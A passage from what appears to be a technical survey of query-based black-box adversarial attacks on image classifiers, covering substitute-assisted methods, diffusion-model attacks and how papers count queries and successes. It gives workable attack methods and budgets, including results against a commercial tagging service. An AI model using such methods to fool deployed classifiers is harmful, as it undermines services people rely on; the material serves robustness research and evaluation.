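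During an attack, MCG also retrains the last three layers of the substitute so that its scores approximate those the attacked classifier has already returned. It then uses the retrained substitute to adapt the generator to the new image, and an ordinary score-based attack starts from the resulting perturbation. The table gives the mean number of queries Square Attack used with and without MCG, on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and a ResNet-50 substitute. The success rate was at least 99% in every case.

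| Attacked classifier | Untargeted, alone | Untargeted, with MCG | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with MCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73 | 32 | 1,098 | 798 |
| VGG-16 | 83 | 25 | 1,113 | 784 |
| WRN-50 | 136 | 60 | 1,679 | 1,149 |
| Inception-v3 | 211 | 124 | 1,789 | 1,455 |

On the first three networks, the median untargeted attack with MCG took one query, so the generator's first attempt fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. In targeted attacks, the saving was only 19% to 32%. MCG, like P-RGF, helped least on Inception-v3.

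Yin and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service trained on an unknown dataset, with 100 images and up to 500 queries each. An attack succeeded if it removed the original top three labels. MCG raised Square Attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and SignHunter's from 51% to 82%. A public ImageNet network was therefore a useful substitute model for attacks on ImageNet photographs, even though the service's design was unknown.

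### The costs that a query count omits

All the query counts above start with the first image the attacker submits to the attacked classifier. By then the attacker needs a trained substitute and, for TREMBA and MCG, a trained generator.

| Attack | Substitute in the ImageNet tests | Further training | Images for that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | ResNet-152 | None | None |
| TREMBA | Four networks | 500 passes over the data per generator | 49,000 |
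| MCG | ResNet-50 | Imitation of PGD, meta-training, and updates during each attack | ImageNet's training photographs of ten classes |

One TREMBA generator processes 49,000 × 500 = 24.5 million images during training, and each targeted class needs its own generator. An attacker who wants to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to train 1,000 generators. Training generators for a few classes may still be worthwhile. On VGG19, TREMBA used about 11,400 fewer queries per targeted image than NES, a saving of about $17 at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries.

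The training images also matter. Huang and Zhang trained on 49,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet's validation set and tested on the other 1,000. Yin and colleagues trained their generator on photographs of the same ten classes they later attacked. An attacker facing a classifier for medical scans or factory parts would have to collect comparable pictures and might also have to train the substitute.

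MCG's substitute model learns from earlier attacks, so each image benefits from queries counted toward previous images. An attacker with only one image has no such history and should expect to save fewer queries.

### BlackboxBench: 16 attacks under common settings

Each of these papers ran its competitors itself. BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues that first appeared in December 2023, puts 16 score-based attacks from 2018 to 2023 into one codebase:

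- **Random search:** SimBA, Parsimonious, Square Attack, PPBA and BABIES.
- **Gradient estimation:** NES, Bandits, ZO-signSGD, SignHunter, AdvFlow and NP-Attack.
- **Assisted by a substitute:** Subspace Attack, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack and MCG.

Zheng and colleagues do not include TREMBA. Their ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one from each class, and five ordinary and three adversarially trained classifiers. Untargeted attacks are capped at 10,000 queries and targeted attacks at 100,000. Targeted attacks aim for the class that the classifier initially ranks in the middle. For each combination, Zheng and colleagues report the success rate and the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks. They limit visual damage only by bounding the perturbation, normally at 0.03 in L-infinity or 3 in L2, and do not measure the damage itself.

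MCG came first overall in the benchmark, with P-RGF close behind. Square Attack was the best random search method and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Baoyuan Wu is a corresponding author on both the benchmark and the MCG paper, so MCG's first place is not an independent result.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the size of the bound affected success rates more than the choice of attack did. Zheng and colleagues write that MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack led at every bound, but in their results at 1/255, Square Attack, which uses no substitute model, tied with MCG for the highest success rate, 31%. Parsimonious reached 27%. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

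NES's 79% is probably due to its settings. Yin and colleagues measured 99.0% for NES on ResNet-18 and 96.5% on WRN-50, with the same cap and a much tighter bound of 0.05. The benchmark's NES probes are ten times as large as those in the original paper, which may worsen its gradient estimates. Common code removes many differences between tests, but someone still has to choose each attack's settings.

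The substitute's advantage appears mainly in the curves of success rate against query budget. The success rates of the same four attacks rose fastest and reached the highest levels. Subspace Attack, the fifth attack with a substitute, was not among them. By 10,000 queries nearly every attack had a high success rate, so a substitute matters most to an attacker with a small query budget. AdvFlow's curve was almost vertical because the attack spent many queries on every image, easy or hard.

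All the attacks failed on some images, and others took far more queries than the rest. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues sorted images by the number of queries they required and mapped the classifier's decisions around examples from each group. The hard images lay deep inside a single class's region, while the easy ones lay close to the borders of several classes. This fits the margin loss, which starts higher for an image far from the boundary. But the maps cover only a few selected images, each map is a flat slice through a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the benchmark gives no measured distances for the whole set.

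Because images differ so much, a ranking could depend on which ones the researchers happened to draw. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test on five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class. The order of the attacks stayed the same and the averages barely changed. Stable success rates were to be expected, because chance alone gives a success rate over 1,000 independent images a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. For mean queries, with a cap of 10,000, the standard deviation can be up to 158, which is more than the gap between many of the better attacks, so their stability is more informative. The test changes only the images, so it doesn't show how the order depends on the substitute.

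### When the substitute is a poor match

In the TREMBA experiments on MobileNetV2, P-RGF took more queries than NES and succeeded less often, on 88.9% of images compared with 97.8%. The gap in success rate was much larger on MNIST. Huang and Zhang gave P-RGF a substitute with the same architecture and training data as the attacked network but different weights, and it succeeded on 68.5% of images, compared with 97.9% for NES. When the attacked network had a different architecture, P-RGF succeeded on 39.9% and NES on 90.3%.

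P-RGF's formula should prevent this, because λ drops to zero when the alignment is poor and the attack goes back to random directions. However, the formula evaluates each step only at the current image. A direction can lower the margin there and still lead to a point where the attack stops making progress. The settings, which included 20 samples per step for every attack, may also have suited P-RGF badly.

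TREMBA also fails when the substitute is a poor match for the target classifier. Yin and colleagues retrained it with ResNet-50 as its only substitute and allowed 10,000 queries. Its targeted success rate was 91.1% on VGG-16, 81.4% on ResNet-18, 60.2% on WRN-50 and 13.3% on Inception-v3. The lower query limit explains some of the drop from Huang and Zhang's results, but not the differences between classifiers. CG-Attack combined with MCG reached 94.9% on Inception-v3.

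Adversarial training weakens the match between substitute and target most consistently. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples rarely carry over between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. Ordinary classifiers respond to most spatial frequencies in an image but largely ignore the very lowest, while adversarially trained ones concentrate on the very lowest, so their gradients have little in common. Against two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, MCG reduced Square Attack's queries by only 8% and 17% and left its success rate unchanged. On one of them, MCG lowered SignHunter's success rate from 88.2% to 86.5% and raised its mean queries from 931 to 1,058. MCG still had the highest success rate against defended classifiers in the benchmark's targeted tests, where the query cap was ten times higher.

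The same mismatch may explain why, in 2025 tests, adversarially trained substitutes did little to help GreedyPixel order the pixels for an attack on ResNet-50.

A substitute model can still save many queries when its training data differs from the target's. Yin and colleagues trained MCG on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but no classes in common with CIFAR-10. MCG reduced Square Attack's query count by 38% to 57%, compared with about 82% when both models were trained on CIFAR-10.

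Architecture is also an unreliable guide to choosing a substitute. In the benchmark's tests of transfer without queries, adversarial examples transferred well within a family of networks but irregularly between families, and some convolutional networks matched a transformer well. Zheng and colleagues propose measuring the match directly, by training a generator of perturbations for each model and comparing the two distributions. They used 100,000 sampled perturbations for the comparison, and training a generator for the attacked classifier first requires scoring many perturbations on it. The test would therefore use more queries than most of the attacks it is meant to improve.

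## Searching inside a diffusion model, without a pixel bound

TREMBA searches a generator's code, but its decoder can only produce perturbations within an L-infinity bound. An attacker can also drop the pixel bound and search the code of a model that generates the whole picture. This produces an unrestricted adversarial example, which may differ from the original by any amount as long as it looks natural and still shows the same thing. For example, shifting the grain in a wooden fence by a few pixels changes thousands of values by large amounts, but hardly anyone would notice.

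*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, a 2026 paper by Yuhang Chen, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues, runs six existing score-based attacks inside a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. With at most 720 queries per image, the strongest basic version cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, while FID rose only from 57.8 to 59.6. But the average pixel change was larger than Square Attack's.

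### AdvFlow: a generative model with the bound still in place

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) is an earlier attack that searches inside a generative model but keeps the pixel bound. It uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns natural images into codes resembling random noise. The flow is trained only on clean images, so the attack needs no substitute classifier. AdvFlow encodes the original, adds noise to the code, decodes each variant in a single pass and uses the classifier's scores for an NES step. It then clips the result to within 8/255 of the original. Because the network is invertible, the code has as many values as the image, so AdvFlow lacks the advantage of TREMBA's smaller search space.

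On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvFlow succeeded on 99.4% of images but needed 949 queries on average. NAttack, which runs much the same search without a generative model, succeeded on every image and needed 238. Both averages cover only images on which every compared attack succeeded. AdvFlow did better on three adversarially trained classifiers, where it succeeded on 40% to 41% of images, compared with 37% to 39% for NAttack, and used about half as many queries.

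The larger benefit was that AdvFlow's images were harder to detect. One detector's accuracy was 95.6% on a test with NAttack's images and 62.2% with AdvFlow's. When Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the trained flow with an untrained one, the detector's accuracy rose to 97.5%, so the images were harder to detect because of what the flow had learned about natural images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the same detector's accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 60.9%.

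### How a diffusion model encodes and rebuilds an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training mixes random noise into a picture x₀ in increasing amounts:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The network sees x_t and predicts the noise in it. If e is the prediction, the model's estimate of the clean picture is

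x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · e) / √α_t.

For example, with α_t = 0.81 and noise of −0.5, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.436 × 0.5 = 0.502. A network that predicts the noise exactly recovers 0.8, and one that predicts noise of −0.4 estimates the original value as 0.75.

With heavy noise, one estimate is too blurry to use, so the model removes the noise in stages. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a version called DDIM, which combines the estimate with a smaller amount of the same predicted noise:

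x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · e.

DDIM sampling adds no fresh random noise, so the same starting point always produces the same picture. In DDIM inversion, an attacker runs the steps backwards, adding predicted noise to a real photograph until it becomes a code from which the model can rebuild the photograph. The rebuilt picture isn't identical, because each backward step predicts the noise from a less noisy image than the matching generation step uses. *There and Back Again* (2024) describes null-text inversion, which reduces this error by adjusting the numbers that represent an empty text prompt.

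Stable Diffusion, the model used in the 2026 attack, does all this on a compressed version of the picture. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which put an autoencoder around the diffusion process so that the network would not use capacity on detail people cannot see. The autoencoder reduces a 224 by 224 colour picture from 150,528 pixel values to 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

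### Five steps back, six rounds of search

The attack generates with 20 DDIM steps in total and uses only the last five:

1. Compress the image and invert it over five steps, giving a partly noisy code. Adjust the empty prompt so that the code rebuilds the original well.
2. Run a score-based attack on the code for at most Q queries. For each query, decode the candidate into a picture and submit it. No number in the code may change by more than 0.1.
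3. Remove one step of noise, using the name of the correct class as the prompt.
4. Attack the new code in the same way, again with at most Q queries and a limit of 0.1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all five steps of noise are gone, then decode the final code.

The search runs once before any noise comes off and once after each of the T = 5 denoising steps, so the most queries an image can take is

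(T + 1) · Q = 6Q,

which is 360 for Q = 60 and 720 for Q = 120. A round stops early if the classifier gets the decoded picture wrong. Denoising then continues and may undo the success, in which case the next round has to find it again.

Inverting more steps would leave more room for changes but would lower image quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* for DiffAttack, which adjusts a diffusion code with the gradients of a substitute model. Without other safeguards, inverting 10 of the 20 steps instead of 5 raised FID from 66.7 to 97.9. A diffusion model sets a picture's layout in its early steps and the fine detail in its late ones, so changing a noisier code can alter the layout.

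Inverting more steps also raises the maximum query count. With Q = 60, inverting one step reduced average accuracy on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to 45.8% with at most 120 queries, while inverting nine steps reduced it to 18.3% with at most 600.

An attacker could instead use the whole query budget on the first code, running every remaining denoising step for each query. When Yuhang Chen and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 with 360 queries, the classifier's accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 21.8% under the alternating search. This approach also took 40 seconds per image instead of 6, although its FID was slightly better (58.6 versus 59.7).

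### What 360 and 720 queries achieve

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. ZO-signSGD was the strongest of the six searches. It draws 30 random directions per update, so a round of 60 queries allows two updates.

| Attack | Most queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
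|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| ZO-signSGD in the diffusion model, Q = 60 | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| ZO-signSGD in the diffusion model, Q = 120 | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| APA-SG | 0 | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |

The clean images have an FID of 57.8 because the reference set is the whole ImageNet validation set, not the 1,000 originals. The relevant measure is therefore the increase over 57.8, which is less than 2 for ZO-signSGD and 14.2 for APA-GC, the strongest attack that relies on transfer from a substitute model. Average accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points across three random seeds.

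A drop in accuracy from 89.4% to 21.3% means a success rate of roughly 76%, and a drop to 12.1% means about 86%. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image at a bound of 0.05, using 73 queries on average. Searching inside a diffusion model therefore doesn't save queries, and the reason to use it is how the images look.

The paper's comparison makes that case hard to judge. The transfer attacks in the table never query the attacked classifier, and each of their scores is an average over all the substitutes tested, while a good attacker would try to choose the best one. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary pixel versions of all six score-based attacks, which would have shown directly what the diffusion model adds.

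Dropping the bound allowed large pixel changes. ZO-signSGD's images at Q = 60 have an average PSNR of 23.25 dB, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 27, compared with 19.4 for Square Attack at a bound of 0.05. Much of this change probably comes from compressing and rebuilding the picture rather than from the attack, since SimBA's images average only 24.5 dB even though it changes very little of the compressed code and usually fails.

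The diffusion attack did at least as well on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. On four of these, ZO-signSGD cut average accuracy from 83.2% to 15.5% at Q = 60 and to 9.6% at Q = 120. These classifiers had been trained on small changes to pixel values, not on the altered textures a diffusion model can produce. All four use defences published by 2018, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

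### Why SimBA did poorly and dense updates did well

The six attacks differ greatly in how much of the code they change at a time.

| Attack in the diffusion model | Numbers changed at a time | Accuracy left, Q = 60 | Accuracy left, Q = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | All | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | All | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | All | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | All | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | One square window | 37.7% | 24.1% |
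| SimBA | One | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Even if all 60 of SimBA's queries in a round succeeded, it would change less than 2% of the code's 3,136 numbers, and by the a·√T formula the change would have an L2 norm of at most 0.1 × √60 ≈ 0.77. A dense attack can change all 3,136 numbers by 0.1 in the same round, for an L2 norm of 0.1 × √3,136 = 5.6. The next denoising step then pulls the code back towards an ordinary picture of the original class, which is more likely to undo a small change.

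SimBA failed partly because it had only 360 queries. In the original pixel version, the median successful attack on ResNet-50 took 944 queries, so SimBA would probably have failed on most images with this budget in pixel space too.

Gradient estimates, however, benefit from the compression. By the q/d rule, an estimate from 30 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the true gradient in 3,136 dimensions, compared with 0.014 in the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space. Bandits loses one of its usual advantages here, because its 28 by 28 grid has a separate cell for every position in the code and so no longer groups neighbours into tiles.

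SimBA's images were the closest to the originals on every full-reference measure in the paper, including SSIM and LPIPS. This is only a weak point in its favor, because the attack left about four in five images correctly classified.

### Two ways to buy more success

In the basic attack, the prompt still names the correct class, so denoising counteracts the search. Yuhang Chen and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from three overlapping clusters. The basic attack fooled a small classifier in only 10 of 100 runs because each denoising step pulled the point back to its own cluster. They therefore tried two ways of changing the prompt.

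At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise once with the class name as the prompt, e(original), and once with the empty prompt, e(empty), then exaggerates the difference:

e = e(empty) + 2.5 · [e(original) − e(empty)].

Adaptive-target guidance (ATG) adds a pull towards the runner-up, the wrong class that the attacked classifier currently scores highest:

s · [e(runner-up) − e(empty)].

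ATG needs only one query per step, or five per image, to find the runner-up. Image quality drops, however, because the model starts to add features of another class to the picture.

Target-search guidance (TSG) keeps the original class name but slightly adjusts the numbers that represent it. At each step, it queries the unchanged prompt and 60 random variations, estimates which direction raises the runner-up class's score, and moves the prompt a little that way. This takes 61 queries per step, or 305 per image, but changes the picture little.

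| ZO-signSGD with | Q | Most queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 60 | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| TSG | 60 | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| No guidance | 120 | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| ATG, s = 1.5 | 120 | 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| ATG, s = 2.5 | 120 | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

TSG is not worth its extra queries for ZO-signSGD. An attacker who instead uses those queries, plus 55 more, on the ordinary search gets lower classifier accuracy and a better FID. TSG is more useful for attacks that search badly inside the diffusion model. SimBA reduced accuracy to 55.0% with TSG at Q = 60, but only to 70.8% without guidance at Q = 120.

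Strengthening ATG gives diminishing returns. The weaker setting lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and raises FID by 3.4. The stronger setting lowers accuracy by only another 1.8 points and raises FID by another 4.4.

Steering towards another class could also produce false successes. If the model turned a picture of a wolf into a convincing husky, "husky" would be the right answer, but the test would record a successful attack. FID can't detect this, because a good picture of a husky also resembles ImageNet photographs. The paper doesn't test whether people would still give the altered images their original label. Its sample pictures mostly show changes in fine texture, and ATG without the search left 85.2% accuracy on ResNet-50, so the guidance alone seldom turns one class into another. The risk is greater when the guidance and the search are combined at the stronger setting.

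### Latent-HSJA: examples that don't survive saving

*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) had already introduced Latent-HSJA, an attack that searches a generator's code without a pixel bound and uses only the classifier's top label. It encodes two faces with StyleGAN2, a face generator. One is the source face, which the result should resemble, and the other is a face of the target, the person the classifier should mistake it for. The search starts at the target's code and moves towards the source's, accepting only faces that the classifier still assigns to the target.

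The method is most useful when queries are scarce. After 500 queries against a face classifier with 307 identities, its LPIPS was 0.164, compared with 0.313 for the same kind of search on pixels. After 20,000 queries, the pixel search had the lower LPIPS, at 0.029 versus 0.049. Latent-HSJA's scores compare the result with the generator's version of the source face, so they leave out encoding errors. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticises the method for these errors, its small search space and its dependence on generators made for one kind of image.

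Na and colleagues state that the success rate is always 100% because the search never leaves the target class. Yuhang Chen and colleagues moved Latent-HSJA into their diffusion model, used it to attack ResNet-50, and measured the classifier's accuracy.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
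| Latent-HSJA | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |
| ZO-signSGD | 360 | 20.8% | 59.6 |
| ZO-signSGD | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |

They explain that many of Latent-HSJA's examples returned to the original class once saved as 8-bit images, but they don't give a count. If every example was misclassified before saving, as the method intends, the remaining accuracy implies that about 379 of the 1,000 images reverted after 360 queries and about 452 after 7,200. ResNet-50 classified 92.7% of the clean images correctly, so the nominal 100% success rate falls to roughly 59% and 51%, respectively.

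Rounding to whole levels shifts each value by at most half a level. This is invisible, but Latent-HSJA is designed to end right at the decision boundary, where almost any shift can change the label. Extra queries move the image along the boundary towards the original, which improves visual quality, as the falling FID indicates, but more of the examples revert when rounded.

Score-based attacks on pixels can have the same problem if they stop as soon as the margin turns negative. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 published tools with their default settings and rechecked the results after rounding. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools. On 100 ImageNet images, the success rate of NES fell from 100% to 53% and that of Bandits from 94% to 11%. A label-only attack that also follows the boundary fell from 100% to 28%. Rounding did not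 lower the success rate of tools that changed pixels by whole levels.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had warned of the problem in 2016 and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. The paper predicted that rounding would degrade the examples slightly and suggested repairing them by changing one pixel at a time. When Bu and colleagues tested the paper's L2 attack on ImageNet, rounding reduced its success rate from 100% to 10%.

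When an attacker uploads image files to a real service, every query has already been rounded. An image that reverts after rounding therefore doesn't count as a success yet, and the attack has to continue. A laboratory test that passes unrounded values to the network leaves out these extra queries and any failures that follow. Rounding each candidate before querying it would include both.

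## How papers count queries and successes

One paper may count an altered image as a success and another as a failure if the image reverts to its original class when saved as an 8-bit file. Papers also differ in their query limits, their perturbation bounds and the images they average over. These choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

### Three conditions for a success

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun describe each paper's definition of success with three switches, w_c, w_q and w_ε, each either 0 or 1. An attack on an image succeeds if

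(the label is wrong or w_c = 0) and w_q·(B − q) ≥ 0 and w_ε·‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where q is the number of queries the attack used, B the query budget and δ the perturbation. Setting a switch to 0 makes its condition true for every image. With all three at 1, the share of successes is the S(B, ε) defined earlier.

Some papers measure an attack without counting wrong labels. The GeoDA and qFool papers, which present label-only attacks, report the median perturbation size after a fixed number of queries. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the altered images fool the classifier.

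Mahmood and Rathbun compare two untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 to show why the conditions matter. They give Square Attack a success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM 100%. The higher rate does not necessarily make ZO-ADMM the stronger attack, because Square Attack had to keep its perturbation within an L2 norm of 5, while they list ZO-ADMM as having no bound.

The point is sound, but both figures are slightly off. Square Attack's should be 92.9%, and the survey's own results table gives ZO-ADMM 98%.

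ZO-ADMM does bound the perturbation. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) minimise the attack loss plus a penalty on the squared L2 norm, subject to an L-infinity bound ε. Their method alternates between two steps. One shrinks the perturbation and clips it to the bound, which takes no queries. The other lowers the loss using a gradient estimate from 20 random directions, which takes 21 queries. If ε is too small for the attack to succeed, they advise raising it. A bound that is raised until the attack succeeds can't cause a failure, so the survey's coding is reasonable in practice. A fair comparison would count only the ZO-ADMM successes with an L2 norm of 5 or less.

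The survey's w_q of 0 for Square Attack is harder to defend, because those tests capped queries at 10,000. The survey also wrongly gives a 0 to P-RGF (capped at 10,000 queries), TREMBA (50,000 in targeted attacks) and PPBA (2,000). At least these four attacks met all three conditions, although Mahmood and Rathbun conclude that none of the score-based attacks in their ImageNet table did.

Even corrected switches would show only whether a limit existed, not its value. On ResNet-50, with an L2 bound of 5, PPBA succeeded on 84.8% of images and Square Attack on 99.3%. Both tests would have the code 1, 1, 1, even though Square Attack was allowed five times as many queries. Listing the values of B and ε would show this difference.

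The choice of images matters too. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's top label. If the classifier already had an image wrong, this rule could count a correction as a successful attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, avoid the ambiguity by testing only images that every attacked classifier labels correctly. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge".)

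### How a hard image raises the average

Suppose two attacks target the same four images, with a cap of 10,000 queries. Attack A succeeds after 100, 200 and 300 queries and fails on the fourth image. Attack B matches A on the first three and succeeds on the fourth after 9,000 queries.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 100% |
| Mean queries, own successes | 200 | 2,400 |
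| Median queries, own successes | 200 | 250 |
| Mean queries, images both solved | 200 | 200 |
| Mean queries, all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 2,650 | 2,400 |

B is at least as good as A at every query budget. An attacker who stopped B after 300 queries per image would get the same three successes as A. But B's mean query count over successes is 12 times A's, because it includes a hard image that A's mean leaves out.

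The median reduces the distortion, but B's is still higher. Taking the median over all four images, with the failure ranked above every success, gives 250 for both and doesn't require assigning the failure a query count. However, if an attack fails on more than half of the images, the median is only known to be above the cap. The median also doesn't show how many queries the hardest images take, since B's would be 250 whether the fourth image took 301 queries or 9,000.

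Counting each failure as the full cap puts B ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the cap. With a cap of 5,000, B would also fail on the fourth image, and both means would be 1,400. With a cap of 100,000, if A still failed on the fourth image, A's mean would be 25,150 and B's would still be 2,400.

### Averages over the images a baseline solved

Moon, An and Song (2019) were concerned that plain averages put stronger attacks at a disadvantage, so in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* they added a column for the images on which NES, the weakest attack in most of their tests, also succeeded.

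Their own attack, Parsimonious, changes every value by either +ε or −ε. They chose these extremes because PGD, a white-box attack, leaves most values there when it runs to convergence. The attack works on blocks of pixels:

1. Measure how much the loss would improve if each block switched from −ε to +ε.
2. Take the block with the largest expected gain and measure it again, because earlier switches may have changed its value. Switch it if it still comes first and still helps.
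3. When no further switch helps, test whether switching any block back would help.
4. Split every block into four and repeat.

Remeasuring only the leading block saves many queries, but it is guaranteed to find the best next switch only if each block's gain shrinks as more blocks switch. Moon and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the gain grows, though they find the method works well in practice.

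They tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained classifier, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a cap of 20,000 queries per image. The last column below is calculated from the published success rates and mean query counts, with each failure counted as 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Success | Mean, own successes | Median, own successes | Mean, images NES solved | Mean, all images |
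|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 | 14,947 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 | 13,005 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 | 11,005 |

Parsimonious uses the fewest queries in every column, but the size of its lead depends on which images are averaged. NES needs 2.3 times as many queries when each attack is averaged over its own successes, 12 times as many on the images where NES succeeded, and 1.4 times as many over all images. The last ratio is small because every attack failed on more than half of the images, and those failures dominate the mean.

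The comparison on images where NES succeeded covers only the easiest 29.5% of the test set. If Parsimonious succeeded on all of those, its other successes took about 2,900 queries each on average. The same calculation gives about 6,300 for Bandits. A reader who saw only the figure of 247 queries would badly underestimate how many it takes to attack a typical image.

The method also depends on the baseline being the weakest attack. In Moon and colleagues' targeted tests on ImageNet, NES succeeded on 99.7% of images and Bandits on 92.3%, so on at least 7.4% of the images NES succeeded and Bandits failed. Bandits' mean over the images NES solved was 26,421 queries, the same as its mean over its own successes, so the average must leave out those failures. Averaging only over images that every attack solved, as the original Square Attack tests did, avoids this problem. But adding one weak attack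 then shrinks the set of images and changes every other attack's average.

### Counting failures at the cap

Li and colleagues introduced PPBA, which adjusts the strengths of low-frequency cosine waves, 1,500 of them on ResNet-50. For each query, it raises, lowers or keeps the strength of each wave, favouring choices that have often reduced the loss before. They report two mean query counts for each attack, one over successes and one over all images. They cap queries at 2,000 because they consider 10,000 unrealistic.

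The two means rank PPBA and Bandits in opposite orders. These results are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity bound of 0.05.

| Classifier | Attack | Success | Mean, own successes | Mean, all images | Area under success curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 84.9% | 409 | 648 | 1,352.7 |
| ResNet-50 | PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 | 1,519.6 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 87.7% | 238 | 454 | 1,526.6 |
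| VGG-16 | PPBA | 98.2% | 337 | 367 | 1,633.1 |

On VGG-16, PPBA's mean query count is 42% higher than Bandits' when only successful attacks are averaged, but 19% lower when all images are included. Li and colleagues note that averaging only over successes makes attacks that often fail look better.

The last column measures the area under the curve of success rate against queries, up to the cap. It looks like a third piece of evidence, but it contains the same information as the mean over all images. An image solved after q_i queries counts towards the success rate from q_i up to the cap B, so it adds B − q_i to the total area. A failed image adds nothing. Averaging over N images gives

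area = (1/N) · Σ (B − min(q_i, B)) = B − (mean over all images).

For PPBA on ResNet-50, subtracting the mean of 481 queries from the 2,000-query limit gives 1,519, which matches the published area apart from rounding. A larger area is therefore not independent evidence of a lower mean.

Both measures also set how much a failure counts against an attack. Under an L2 bound of 5 on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 87.0% of images with a mean of 604 queries per success, and PPBA succeeded on 84.8% with a mean of 430. With failures counted as 2,000 queries, PPBA has the lower overall mean, 668 compared with 779. If each failure counted as more than about 7,300 queries, SimBA-DCT would have the lower mean. The choice between them depends on how much the attacker values an extra success.

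Plotting the full curve of success rate against query count avoids choosing a penalty. An attack whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every budget tested, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Moon and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and BlackboxBench all plot such curves. Square Attack's schedule of square sizes depends on the query budget, so its curve from a 10,000-query run may understate how well it would do in a run planned for 1,000.

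Mixing the two kinds of mean can make a table meaningless. In their summary of results on ResNet-50, Mahmood and Rathbun list 668 queries for PPBA, averaged over all images, and 616 for Square Attack, averaged over successes only. PPBA's mean is lower when both are computed the same way, at 430 against 616 over successes and 668 against about 682 over all images, with failures counted at each paper's own cap. Neither comparison is fair, though, because Square Attack could use up to 10,000 queries on hard images and PPBA only 2,000. SPARC's main comparison has a related fault, since it mixes average perturbation sizes with upper limits.

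### Weak baselines and running time

A correctly calculated average can still mislead if a new attack is compared with one designed for attackers with less information. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that many papers made this kind of comparison between a new attack and older ones.

Suya and colleagues used ODS-RGF to demonstrate the problem. This attack uses four substitute models to choose its search directions, but its original paper compared it with Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack access to the same four models in a simple way, by first generating adversarial examples on the substitutes and then running Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed.

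| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

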